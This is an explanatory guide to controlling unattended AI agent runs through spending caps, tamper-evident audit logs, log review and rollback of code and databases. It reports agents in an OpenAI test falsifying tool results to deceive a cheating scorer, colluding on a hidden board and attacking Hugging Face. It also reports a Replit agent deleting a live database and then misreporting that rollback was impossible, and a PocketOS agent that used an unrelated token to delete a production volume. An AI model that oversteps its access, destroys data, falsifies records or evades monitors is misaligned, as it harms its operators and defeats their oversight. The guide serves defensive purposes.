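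The total cost of rented machines isn't known when the agent rents them, because it depends on how long they run. Four machines at $2 an hour each cost $8 if the agent shuts them down after an hour and $64 if they run for eight hours overnight. The engineer can reserve the maximum cost only if the machines have a shutdown deadline. The cloud provider should enforce that deadline in case the agent fails to shut the machines down or has already stopped running.

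Sellers also need a way to tell whether anyone authorised an agent's order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates for this, which are digital statements of what the buyer permits, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A buyer who is present signs the finished basket. For unattended purchases, the buyer signs conditions in advance, such as the product, a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy when an offer meets them.

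An agent has more room to choose badly when the user signs conditions than when she signs a basket, which is like approving one exact action. If the engineer authorises test machines for up to $100 but forgets to specify the type, machines of the wrong type still satisfy her mandate. Her signature proves what she permitted, which may help in a dispute but may also make it harder for her to claim that she never agreed to the purchase.

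A signature also doesn't show whether the agent has already used the mandate. If the agent presents the same $100 mandate to ten sellers at once, each can confirm that the signature is valid. To prevent ten charges, the wallet or bank that releases the money has to keep a shared count and reserve the $100 for the first seller.

### Which payments can be reversed

How much money a buyer can recover from a bad purchase depends on how it was paid for. Card payments offer the most protection. If a seller charges without permission or never delivers, the buyer can dispute the payment, often for several months afterwards, and her bank may take the money back from the seller through a chargeback. But chargebacks are meant for fraud and broken promises, and a seller who delivered exactly what the agent ordered has kept its promise. The buyer may also have trouble showing that a purchase was unauthorised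 if she gave the agent her card details. Under US rules for consumers' electronic payments, a transfer by someone to whom the customer gave access generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. How such rules apply to AI agents is unsettled, and many of the rules don't protect companies.

The rules for reversing bank transfers vary more. In the euro area, a consumer can reclaim an authorised direct debit, where the seller collects the money, within eight weeks without giving a reason. If she sends the money herself, her bank can ask for it back, but the recipient usually has to agree once it has arrived. In the United States, the sender of a payment through the ACH network can reverse certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, within five banking days. A completed wire transfer is normally final.

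With Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies, no bank or operator can reverse a confirmed payment, so the buyer depends on the recipient to send the money back. Some companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them at a particular address. Freezing may stop a thief from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the buyer. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until delivery, can help if both sides agree to it beforehand.

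An overnight agent should pay by card where it can, with a low total spending limit. If it has to use cryptocurrency, the simplest cap is a separate wallet containing only as much as the engineer is prepared to lose, with no automatic top-up.

### Half-finished work and cheap mistakes

A cap can stop a run partway through a task. The agent may have changed half of a customer database or sent 120 of 200 emails, and somebody then has to repair or complete the work. It is safer to stop new work at, say, 90% of the budget and keep the rest for finishing the current step or restoring the previous state. This reserve has to be large enough to do either, and the agent shouldn't be able to spend it on anything else.

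Cutting off the model can increase other costs. If the engineer relies on the agent to shut down the rented machines and it runs out of tokens at two in the morning, the machines keep running until she arrives. An automatic shutdown time avoids this because it doesn't depend on the agent.

Caps on money also do almost nothing to prevent mistakes that cost little money to make, such as sending 200 emails with the wrong price. A cap on the number of messages is more useful, since a limit of 200 would prevent the agent from sending the whole batch twice or emailing every customer. But even a limit of one email would not prevent the agent from sending a harmful one.

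## Logs: recording and reading what a run did

If one of the night's 200 emails does harm, the engineer needs to know what it contained, who received it, why the agent sent it, and whether the agent made the same mistake anywhere else. An audit log can supply most of this information, as long as the agent can't alter it and somebody reads it.

### Audit logs and other records

People use the word "log" for several kinds of record. A debugging trace helps developers find faults in the agent's software. It may contain every internal step, but developers can usually edit it, switch it off or keep only part of it, so an action missing from the trace may still have happened. The reasoning text that the model writes before acting can show what an action was meant to achieve, but it may also describe an action that never follows or give a reason that isn't the real one. The agent's own summary is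 the quickest to read but the weakest evidence, because it leaves out any mistake the agent didn't detect. It can also be wrong, as when the Replit agent reported that deleted data could not be restored.

An audit log records what software outside the agent observed, including approvals. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but security staff still have to work out why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, each approval decision, the results of tool calls, and the network requests that its rules allowed or blocked.

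### What an entry contains

Each entry needs the time, the agent's identity, the exact action, its result, the permission behind it and a reference for any effect outside the company. Suppose the engineer's emails waited overnight and she approved them at eight in the morning. The entry for one of them might look like this:

| Field | Entry 847 |
|---|---|
| Time | Proposed 01:04:12, sent 08:06:31 (UTC) |
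| Agent | Agent 2, started by agent 1, in run 2217 for the engineer |
| Action | Send message 46 of the batch to customer 3107; digest of the full text 9c41… |
| Result | The mail service accepted the message at 08:06:32 |
| Permission | Approval 58, by the engineer at 08:05:10, for this exact batch of 200 |
| Outside reference | Message 77-20418 in the mail service's records |

The agent field names two agents because one handed the work to the other. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent member of such a chain. If the entry named only agent 2, it wouldn't show whose authority agent 2 was using.

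The result is "accepted" because the mail service has confirmed only that, and the message may still bounce. The outside reference lets the engineer look up what happened next. If a customer complains, the engineer can also start from the message in the mail service and find out who approved it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Always-On Agents* that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to whatever authorised them.

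The logging software should record each action before the agent takes it and add the result afterwards. If it waits until the action is finished, a crash can leave no record of an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

### Why the agent must not write its own log

An agent that can write to its log might delete entries by accident while clearing old files, or it might falsify them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. The agents believed that an automated scorer would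 read the transcripts to check for cheating.

Some succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls with falsified results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" was followed by the output "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run in its place. All the cases the researchers found were obvious tests like this. Other agents considered editing the log files inside their own sandboxes but realised that these weren't the authoritative copy.

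The authoritative copy of a log belongs on a system the agent can't reach. The software that runs the agent's tool calls should be able to add entries but not change or delete existing ones.

### How chained hashes reveal a change

People and other programs may still be able to alter the log, and chained hashes make such changes visible. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint as the digest of an approved request. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

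$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash and *H* is the function that computes it. With invented hashes of four characters (real ones usually have 64), three entries might read:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer approves the batch | 0000 | a91c |
| 2 | The agent emails customer 3107 | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | The agent emails customer 3108 | 5e07 | d2b8 |

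If someone changes the customer in entry 2 to 3170, recomputing that entry's hash gives, say, 7f3e, which doesn't match the 5e07 in the log. If they replace 5e07 with 7f3e, entry 3 still contains 5e07. To hide the change, they have to recompute the hash of every later entry too, and then the last hash is no longer d2b8.

This works only if somebody has kept a copy of d2b8 elsewhere. Otherwise, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can rebuild the chain to match. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the latest entries. Without entry 3, the other two still fit together, but the log ends in 5e07 instead of d2b8. The engineer could have the software send the latest hash to a separate account every minute, which would leave at most a minute's entries unprotected.

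Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a variant in which the software signs each entry with a key the agent doesn't hold, chains the signatures and stores them where the agent can't reach them. (The article's writer is building a tool that does this.) The agent can't forge an entry, but anyone who holds the key still can. Neither method restores the original text, so the log also needs a backup.

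### What an intact log doesn't prove

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries were true. The falsified results in OpenAI's transcripts would have passed the test because they were already false when they entered the record.

The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the agent writes a script that contacts the mail service directly, the logging software may not record the emails, and an action that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain. Comparing the log with a record kept by someone else can reveal such actions. If the log contains 200 emails and the mail service sent 203, three went out by another route.

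Wijk and colleagues used a comparison like this to check how complete their transcripts were. The agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and the researchers had a copy of it. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely sender for six more, and no sender for the last one. The transcripts therefore included nearly all the agents that mattered, but not everything those agents did. Machine resets had erased the records of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

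The researchers had based their first two drafts on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which did much worse in the same kind of test. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity, so reading those transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the rest.

Outside records also have gaps. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a separate incident in which outsiders found about 18,000 posts on the public internet from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on an old German-language wiki that saves every edit longer than 64 characters. The outsiders used the edit history to rebuild deleted pages, but a few pages are permanently lost, and the outsiders had no access to the agents' reasoning.

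### Reading 1,000 entries

Even a complete and truthful log is useless until someone reads it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been hacking through several systems for two months before anyone realised. OpenAI couldn't count on the agents to report the hacking either. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

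Reading the engineer's 1,000 log entries takes 2.8 hours at ten seconds each. If she runs three such agents every night, reading their logs is a full-time job, and her attention will probably fade, as it did for Anthropic's testers. She can instead read a sample, have another model summarise the log, or set alarms that go off during the run.

Reading a random sample of entries will usually catch a common mistake but miss a rare one. The formula for at least one error in a run gives her rough chance of seeing at least one bad entry, with *p* as the share of bad entries and *n* as the number she reads. If all 200 emails have the wrong price, 20% of the entries are bad, and reading ten gives her an 89% chance of finding the mistake. If one entry in 1,000 is a wrong deletion, reading 100 entries takes about 17 minutes and gives her a 10% chance of seeing it. She would have to read 950 for a 95%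 chance.

She can do better by reading every entry for an action that left the sandbox and sampling the rest. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 7.2% involved a request to leave the sandbox. At that rate she would have 72 entries to read, which would take 12 minutes. Her run has at least 200 such entries because of the emails, but the emails share a template, so she can check the text once and then the list of recipients.

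Isolated entries are also hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues found that messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without the surrounding context. Reading ten stretches of ten consecutive entries takes no longer than reading 100 scattered ones and can reveal a harmful sequence of harmless-looking actions, but it covers fewer separate parts of the night.

Alarms and the monitors that check a whole run can both catch a mistake while the agent is still working. At OpenAI, when security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious. OpenAI doesn't publish how much this process misses. This kind of alarm depends on the security software finding something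 unusual, and the wrong price in the engineer's emails would look normal.

False alarms also use up reading time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a night and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about ten false alarms. If the agent also makes one serious error a night and the alarm always catches it, only about one alarm in 11 is real. Unless the alarm pauses the run, somebody has to be awake to respond to all 11.

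A model can read the entire log in minutes, and on the largest runs this is the only practical way to read it all. OpenAI's July incident is the best public test of how well this works.

### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers received a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries because the agents had split their files into fragments. By the last visit they also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

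Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read the whole set even if every transcript were only that long. The researchers used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The same model also accounted for about 5% of the attackers.

The researchers ran 12 searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the top-rated entries along with a random selection and wrote reports. The researchers then read reports and checked selected passages against the transcripts. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

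The researchers didn't have time to read even the reports in full. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers read little of the final results for three of the 12 searches, including the one for agents evading security checks.

The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked the falsified tool calls. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 cases but still missed the falsification by the agent that had started the message board. A model's summary therefore depends heavily on what somebody thought to ask, and it can miss things even when asked about them.

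The AI readers also tended to accept the agents' own view of events. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look innocent. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was, above all, "very credulous".

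Missing fields caused some of the difficulty. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The agents had also chosen their own names, and the researchers took "PHASEONE" for a project stage until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent. A time and a fixed identity in every entry would have prevented both problems.

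Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by then agents had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on, and the searches could have missed subtler falsification. The researchers don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but aren't confident that they would have noticed them. Greenblatt expects this problem to get worse, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). He saw no strong reason to think that the AI readers would sabotage this investigation, but he doubts that this will stay true.

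OpenAI also chose the dates of the inquiry, could remove non-public information from the report, and agreed with the researchers to leave out questions such as whether its safeguards had worked. The Indian Express treats these limits as a sign of how little outside scrutiny the company accepts. But OpenAI twice invited the researchers back with more data, and they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

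People who use a model to read logs can plant known mistakes to measure how often it ordinarily misses them, as with planted approval requests. Using a model from a different developer than the agent's may make it less likely to favour the agent. But neither precaution protects much against a model that detects the test and behaves well only then.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The logging duties start when Article 14 does, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment setting these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026. Like Article 14, the logging duties probably wouldn't cover the engineer's own agent.

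The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification. That log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute advises deciding what to log based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

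Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the same minimum applies to deployers, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, so a deployer that stores its logs but never looks at them may still be in breach.

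None of these articles requires hashes or signatures. An editable log can still help an engineer find a mistake, and she can check it against the mail service's records. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without leaving a trace. But a company that has to convince a regulator would be in a much stronger position with a hash chain.

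*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody really exercised. It is debatable whether the law requires more than these logs, given how little it specifies, but recording more is sound practical advice. For example, an entry showing that the engineer approved 200 emails four seconds after opening the request would be strong evidence that she didn't read them closely.

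### The privacy cost of recording everything

A log that records everything copies all the data the agent handles. On the engineer's run, that includes customers' details from the database, the text of every email and any passwords the agent comes across. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. The log also contains what employees typed. Codex has a setting for recording prompts, which is switched on in OpenAI's published example. Over months, prompts can reveal when someone works, what she doesn't know and which mistakes she makes. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

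Leaving the prompts and the reasoning out of the log also causes problems. Without the prompt, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Wijk and colleagues could explain why agents joined the attack only because they had the agents' reasoning, which the outsiders studying the wiki posts lacked.

Tamper evidence makes privacy harder to protect, because deleting a customer's details from a chained entry breaks the chain. The entry for customer 3107 avoids this by holding only a customer number and a digest, while the full text sits in a separate store, where the company can delete it later without breaking the chain. The software should add a random number to the text before computing the digest, and delete it along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message or an address, compute its digest and compare it with the one in the entry. The customer number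 is still personal data as long as the company can look up whose it is, so the entries need an expiry date as well.

Operators can reasonably keep the short entries for a year and the full text for 30 days, or longer if someone opens an investigation. For a high-risk system, they would have to keep the text for the full six months wherever it is part of the required log. Thirty days is enough only if people usually find mistakes by then, and a customer who gets a wrong price by email may not notice until the next quarterly bill.

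## Rolling back code, files and databases

An audit log can show the engineer that her agent rewrote the billing code on a false assumption at 1:12 a.m., but she needs rollback to restore the old code. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state.

Rollback is easy to confuse with compensation, such as a refund, and with retrying, which repeats only the failed action. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice. Restoring the previous evening's database deletes the record of the second charge but doesn't return her money, and the company loses its record that it owes her a refund.

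### When rollback works

Rollback works only if someone saved the earlier state, the saved copy survived the mistake, and nobody outside the system has acted on the changed state.

The first condition takes preparation, because the old version of a file must be saved before the agent overwrites it. The second depends on where the copy is kept. A copy next to the original, or one that the agent's own credentials can delete, may disappear along with it. A live duplicate doesn't solve this, because it repeats every change, including deletions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes such a deletion at UniSuper, a large Australian retirement fund. Google's duplication of the data across a region did not prevent it, and the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a backup at another company.

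The third condition can fail even when the backups are perfect. If the agent posts a wrong price on the company's website at 1 a.m. and a customer orders at 3 a.m., restoring the page at 8 a.m. doesn't cancel the order. Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that restores files, databases and settings after an agent's mistake, but its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

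### How git keeps earlier versions

Git saves earlier states of a project as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of every tracked file, with a message, a date and a reference to the previous commit. Git stores an unchanged file only once, so hundreds of snapshots can take up little space. Each commit's name is a hash that also covers the previous commit's name, as in a chained log.

A git branch is a movable pointer to one commit. When the agent commits its work, git creates a new snapshot and moves the pointer to it, leaving the older snapshots unchanged.

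Git has two main ways to go back. `git reset` moves the branch pointer to an earlier commit, so the later ones drop out of the branch. `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses the changes made by an earlier one. Reset is rollback in the strict sense, while revert is closer to compensation because the mistake stays in the history even though the files no longer contain it.

An agent should also have its own working copy. Git can attach a second folder, called a worktree, to the same repository, with its own files and branch. Several agents can then work at once without overwriting each other's files, and the engineer's folder stays as she left it. But all the worktrees share one history, so an agent in one can delete a branch that belongs to another. A full copy of the repository inside the agent's sandbox is safer, as long as the agent can't overwrite the original on the company's server.

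### Rolling back the repository step

Before she goes home at ten, the engineer runs four commands:

```
git status
git tag before-run
git push origin before-run
git worktree add -b night-run ../night-run before-run
```

The first command lists any changes she hasn't committed, and she commits them before going on. The second gives the current commit a permanent name, `before-run`. The third copies that commit and its history to the company's server, so they survive if the agent damages her machine. The fourth creates a separate folder for the agent, with a new branch called `night-run`.

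By morning the agent has made 40 commits, and the company's tests fail. She can list the commits with `git log --oneline before-run..night-run`, but reading all 40 would take a while. Git can search for the first bad one instead:

```
cd ../night-run
git bisect start night-run before-run
git bisect run ./test.sh
git bisect reset
```

Git tests a commit near the middle of the night's work. If it passes, the fault came later; otherwise, the fault was already there. Each test halves the number of commits that could have introduced the fault, so 40 commits need at most six tests. This works only if the tests detect the fault and keep failing once it appears. The last command returns the folder to its state at the end of the night's work.

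Suppose the search identifies commit `4f2a9c1`. If little else depends on it, she can undo it alone:

```
git revert 4f2a9c1
```

If later commits changed the same lines, git stops and asks her to choose between the versions. If much of the later work builds on the mistake, she may prefer to return to the commit just before it:

```
git branch night-run-full
git reset --hard 4f2a9c1~1
```

The first line puts a second pointer on the complete night's work, so she can copy useful parts from it later. The second moves `night-run` back and changes the tracked files to match. If she forgets the first line, `git reflog` lists where the branch used to point, and git normally keeps the abandoned commits for at least 30 days. However, `--hard` also discards uncommitted edits, which the reflog can't recover.

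If the whole night was a waste, she can clear all of it:

```
git reset --hard before-run
git clean -nd
git clean -fd
```

Reset doesn't remove new files that the agent never committed. The second command lists them and the third deletes them. She could also leave the folder alone, because the company's main branch never changed. If the agent's work had already reached that branch and colleagues had copied it, revert would be better.

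### What git doesn't protect

Git can restore only what someone has committed to it, and only while a copy of the history survives.

| What the agent damages | Why git may not help | What could |
|---|---|---|
| Edits since the last commit | No commit contains them | More frequent commits, or a snapshot of the whole disk |
| Ignored files, such as local passwords and settings | The project tells git to skip them | A separate backup |
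| Customer records | Git holds the code that uses the database but not the database's contents | Database backups |
| Rented machines | Git may hold the settings that created them but not the data on their disks | The cloud provider's disk snapshots |
| A branch on the shared server | A forced push makes the server accept the agent's version of the history | A server rule against forced pushes, or a colleague's copy |

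An agent can lose ignored files while tidying up. Adding `x` to `git clean -fd` makes it also delete everything git ignores, which may include the only copy of a password file. Git keeps its history in a hidden folder that is normally inside the project, so an agent that deletes the whole project folder usually deletes the history too. The copy on the server is then the main way to recover it.

The server should refuse forced pushes and deletions on important branches, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to change that rule. Many companies publish new code automatically whenever the main branch changes. Reverting a commit then publishes the old code again, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it was live.

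### Snapshots built into coding agents

Claude Code also saves its own snapshots, which a user can restore from a menu. According to Anthropic's documentation, it takes one before each user prompt. That suits a programmer who sends a prompt every few minutes, but if the engineer sends a single prompt at ten and goes home, her only restore point for the night is from before the run started.

The snapshots also cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes or moves a file with a shell command, the menu can't undo it. The menu also usually can't undo the work of subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. The snapshots normally leave out the user's manual changes and changes from other sessions, unless they affect files the current session has also edited. When restoring, Claude Code skips linked files and warns the user how many it skipped. Linked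 files are common in projects where a tool shares one copy of a file between several folders.

Claude Code keeps file versions for the latest 100 snapshots in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic describes the feature as a way to recover quickly within a session and tells users to keep using git. The snapshots don't cover file changes made by shell commands, and *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the manual for another coding agent, CodeBuddy, lists the same gap.

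This gap matters for unattended runs because an agent restructuring a repository may well move and delete files through the shell. Saving the whole folder before each risky command covers more. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) proposes a system that records the state before a destructive action so that it can be restored, as Caper does with its trial runs. The prototype blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks, but that result is little evidence of how well it restores files.

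Restoring files also leaves the agent's context out of date. Claude Code lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. If she restores only the code, the conversation still includes the agent writing functions that no longer exist, and the agent may try to use them. A rollback should never include the audit log, because that would erase the record of the mistake. This is another reason to keep the log on a separate system.

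### Restoring a database

Databases are harder to roll back than code because customers keep using them while the agent works. Suppose a company saves a full copy of its database at 10 p.m., an agent damages the prices at 1:12 a.m., and an engineer notices at 8 a.m. If she restores the 10 p.m. copy, she loses ten hours of entries, including those customers made before the mistake.

Many databases support recovery to a chosen point in time, which reduces this loss. PostgreSQL, for example, writes each change to a log before it updates the stored data. If the company archives that log, the engineer can restore the 10 p.m. copy and have the database replay the changes up to 1:11. She loses only the entries from the last six hours and 49 minutes. Recovery needs an unbroken log from the full copy onwards, so the agent must not have access to the archive either.

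Those last entries may include new customers and payments, and she can usually save most of them. She restores the 1:11 version as a second database and leaves the live one in place. For each price the agent changed, she compares the value before the mistake, the value the agent wrote and the value now. If the agent's value is still there, a script can restore the old one. If the value has changed again since, a person has to decide which one is right. A customer may also have upgraded at seven in the morning because of the wrong price, and the engineer can't work out whether to honour it just by comparing the databases.

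It is cheaper to cancel a bad change before it becomes permanent. A database can group changes into a transaction, and until the transaction commits, one command undoes the whole group. If a script expects to update 200 customers and the database reports 48,000, the script can cancel the transaction without anyone having to wake up. (Some databases make structural changes, such as deleting a column, permanent immediately, so this doesn't always work.)

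Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use a fixed script for critical tasks such as updating a database. The script can also write an "undo file", which contains either the original state or the exact operation that restores it. For the engineer's migration, the file could list each customer's old values. If the agent deletes a column, the file has to contain the column's data, because reversing the deletion would only create an empty column with the same name.

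### How far back the copies go

Restoring a backup can undo a database mistake only if someone notices the mistake while a copy from before it still exists. Railway, which hosts software and databases, offers daily copies that last six days, weekly copies that last 27 and monthly copies that last 89 (*Backups*). With only daily copies, a restore can lose almost a day of entries, and a mistake that goes unnoticed for a week is in every copy. Monthly copies go back further, but they are scheduled 30 days apart, so the oldest one is sometimes just 59 days old.

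*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2) describes a Railway customer who repeatedly tried and failed to restore a backup. Railway's staff eventually found that the rows had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup held an empty database. They recovered the data another way. The customer might have found out sooner by test-restoring a backup and counting the rows.

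Railway's restore procedure helps with newer entries because it attaches the restored copy as a new volume (a virtual disk) and keeps the old one, so the engineer could compare the two. But Railway warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### The Replit database

After a Replit agent deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and called its conduct "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). It also wrongly told Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, that rollback wouldn't work.

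Patrick Purvis, a Replit spokesperson, told IT Brew that the platform's saved states had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said a rollback was impossible. Replit then changed the agent to search the company's documentation before answering such questions. Replit had an interest in playing down the incident, but Lemkin got his data back.

The agent had given an answer about backups without checking whether any existed. A false answer like this can cause further damage if someone believes it and starts re-entering data or deletes the damaged system to start over. After an overnight deletion, the engineer should stop the agent and anything else that writes to the database, then check with the hosting company before accepting that the data is gone.

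### PocketOS and the conflicting reports

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent found that its credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway. The volume held the live database. To delete it, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

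PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to the post, the call also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of their customers had already arrived to collect cars.

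Later reports disagree about how much data was recovered. Techzine, drawing on Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, says that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. Computing's article relies on Crane's first post, written when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his later announcement that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again "with all their data".

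PocketOS probably got everything back. Crane and Railway both say that Railway recovered the data, and Crane had little reason to cover for Railway, since he had publicly attacked it and contacted lawyers the day before. No outsider has checked the restored database, so the claim that Railway recovered all the data still rests on the company's word.

The reported times conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different events. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane says that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, counted from when the two men connected. Mondaq's legal commentary mentions an outage of more than 30 hours, which started with the deletion.

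The data survived because Railway had copies that the agent couldn't delete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But Crane didn't know this on Saturday and couldn't restore the copies himself, so PocketOS's recovery depended on reaching someone at Railway. In the meantime, the businesses had been working from a three-month-old copy, and anything they entered there would have needed merging with the recovered data.

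The off-site copies don't protect against every kind of deletion. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same help after a command inside the database deleted its tables. The answer marked as the solution was that Railway couldn't undo it. The volume was intact, so the safeguards that had rescued PocketOS did not apply, and the customer had no backups of their own. An agent with a database password can cause this kind of loss without using the hosting account.

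Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made in its dashboard. The delay would protect the engineer's overnight run but may be too short for a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before she returns on Monday morning.

### Undoing eight hours of work

A longer run makes rollback more disruptive, even when it works perfectly. If the engineer undoes the faulty change by returning the repository to its state at ten, she also loses eight hours of other work, most of which may be good. If she removes only the faulty change, later work that depends on it may break.

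Suppose the night's work consists of 40 small changes of 12 minutes each, and one of them is bad. It is equally likely to be any of the 40, and each later change has a 20% chance of depending on it, directly or through other changes. If the agent makes one commit at the end, undoing it discards all eight hours. With a commit for each change, she can return to the one just before the mistake. That discards the bad change and everything after it, on average

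$$\frac{40+1}{2} = 20.5$$

changes, or about four hours of work. If she can tell which later changes depend on the bad one, she can revert only those. The average then falls to

$$1 + 0.2 \times \frac{40-1}{2} = 4.9$$

changes, which is about an hour.

Four commits, each covering two hours of work, would help much less. Each would contain ten changes, and the later commits would almost certainly depend on something in the bad one, so she would discard five hours of work on average.

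The one-hour figure assumes she can identify the dependent changes. Git reports a conflict when two commits change the same lines, but it doesn't detect that a new invoice page relies on a wrong assumption in another file. Tests catch some of these cases, and clear commit messages help with others. Each commit should therefore contain one complete change that passes the tests, and file renames should be separate from changes to what the code does. In a small example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user uses the agent's own snapshots to keep a restructured file but undo the tests the agent added afterwards.

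Over a long run, an agent may stop following an instruction to commit often, as it may with any instruction, so the software around it can also commit on a timer. These automatic commits may include half-finished changes, which makes them harder to revert cleanly, but they save work that would otherwise have no snapshot. The hourly reviews are a good time to tag a version that someone has checked.

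The engineer also has to keep the code and the database compatible. Her agent changed the database to match the new code, so last night's code may fail if she restores it alone. She can take a database snapshot each time she tags a checked version and give both the same label. A safer migration adds the new columns but keeps the old ones for a few weeks, updating both, so either version of the code can run. If she goes back to the old version, the 200 customers will still have emails describing the new one.

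## Why a sent email cannot be rolled back

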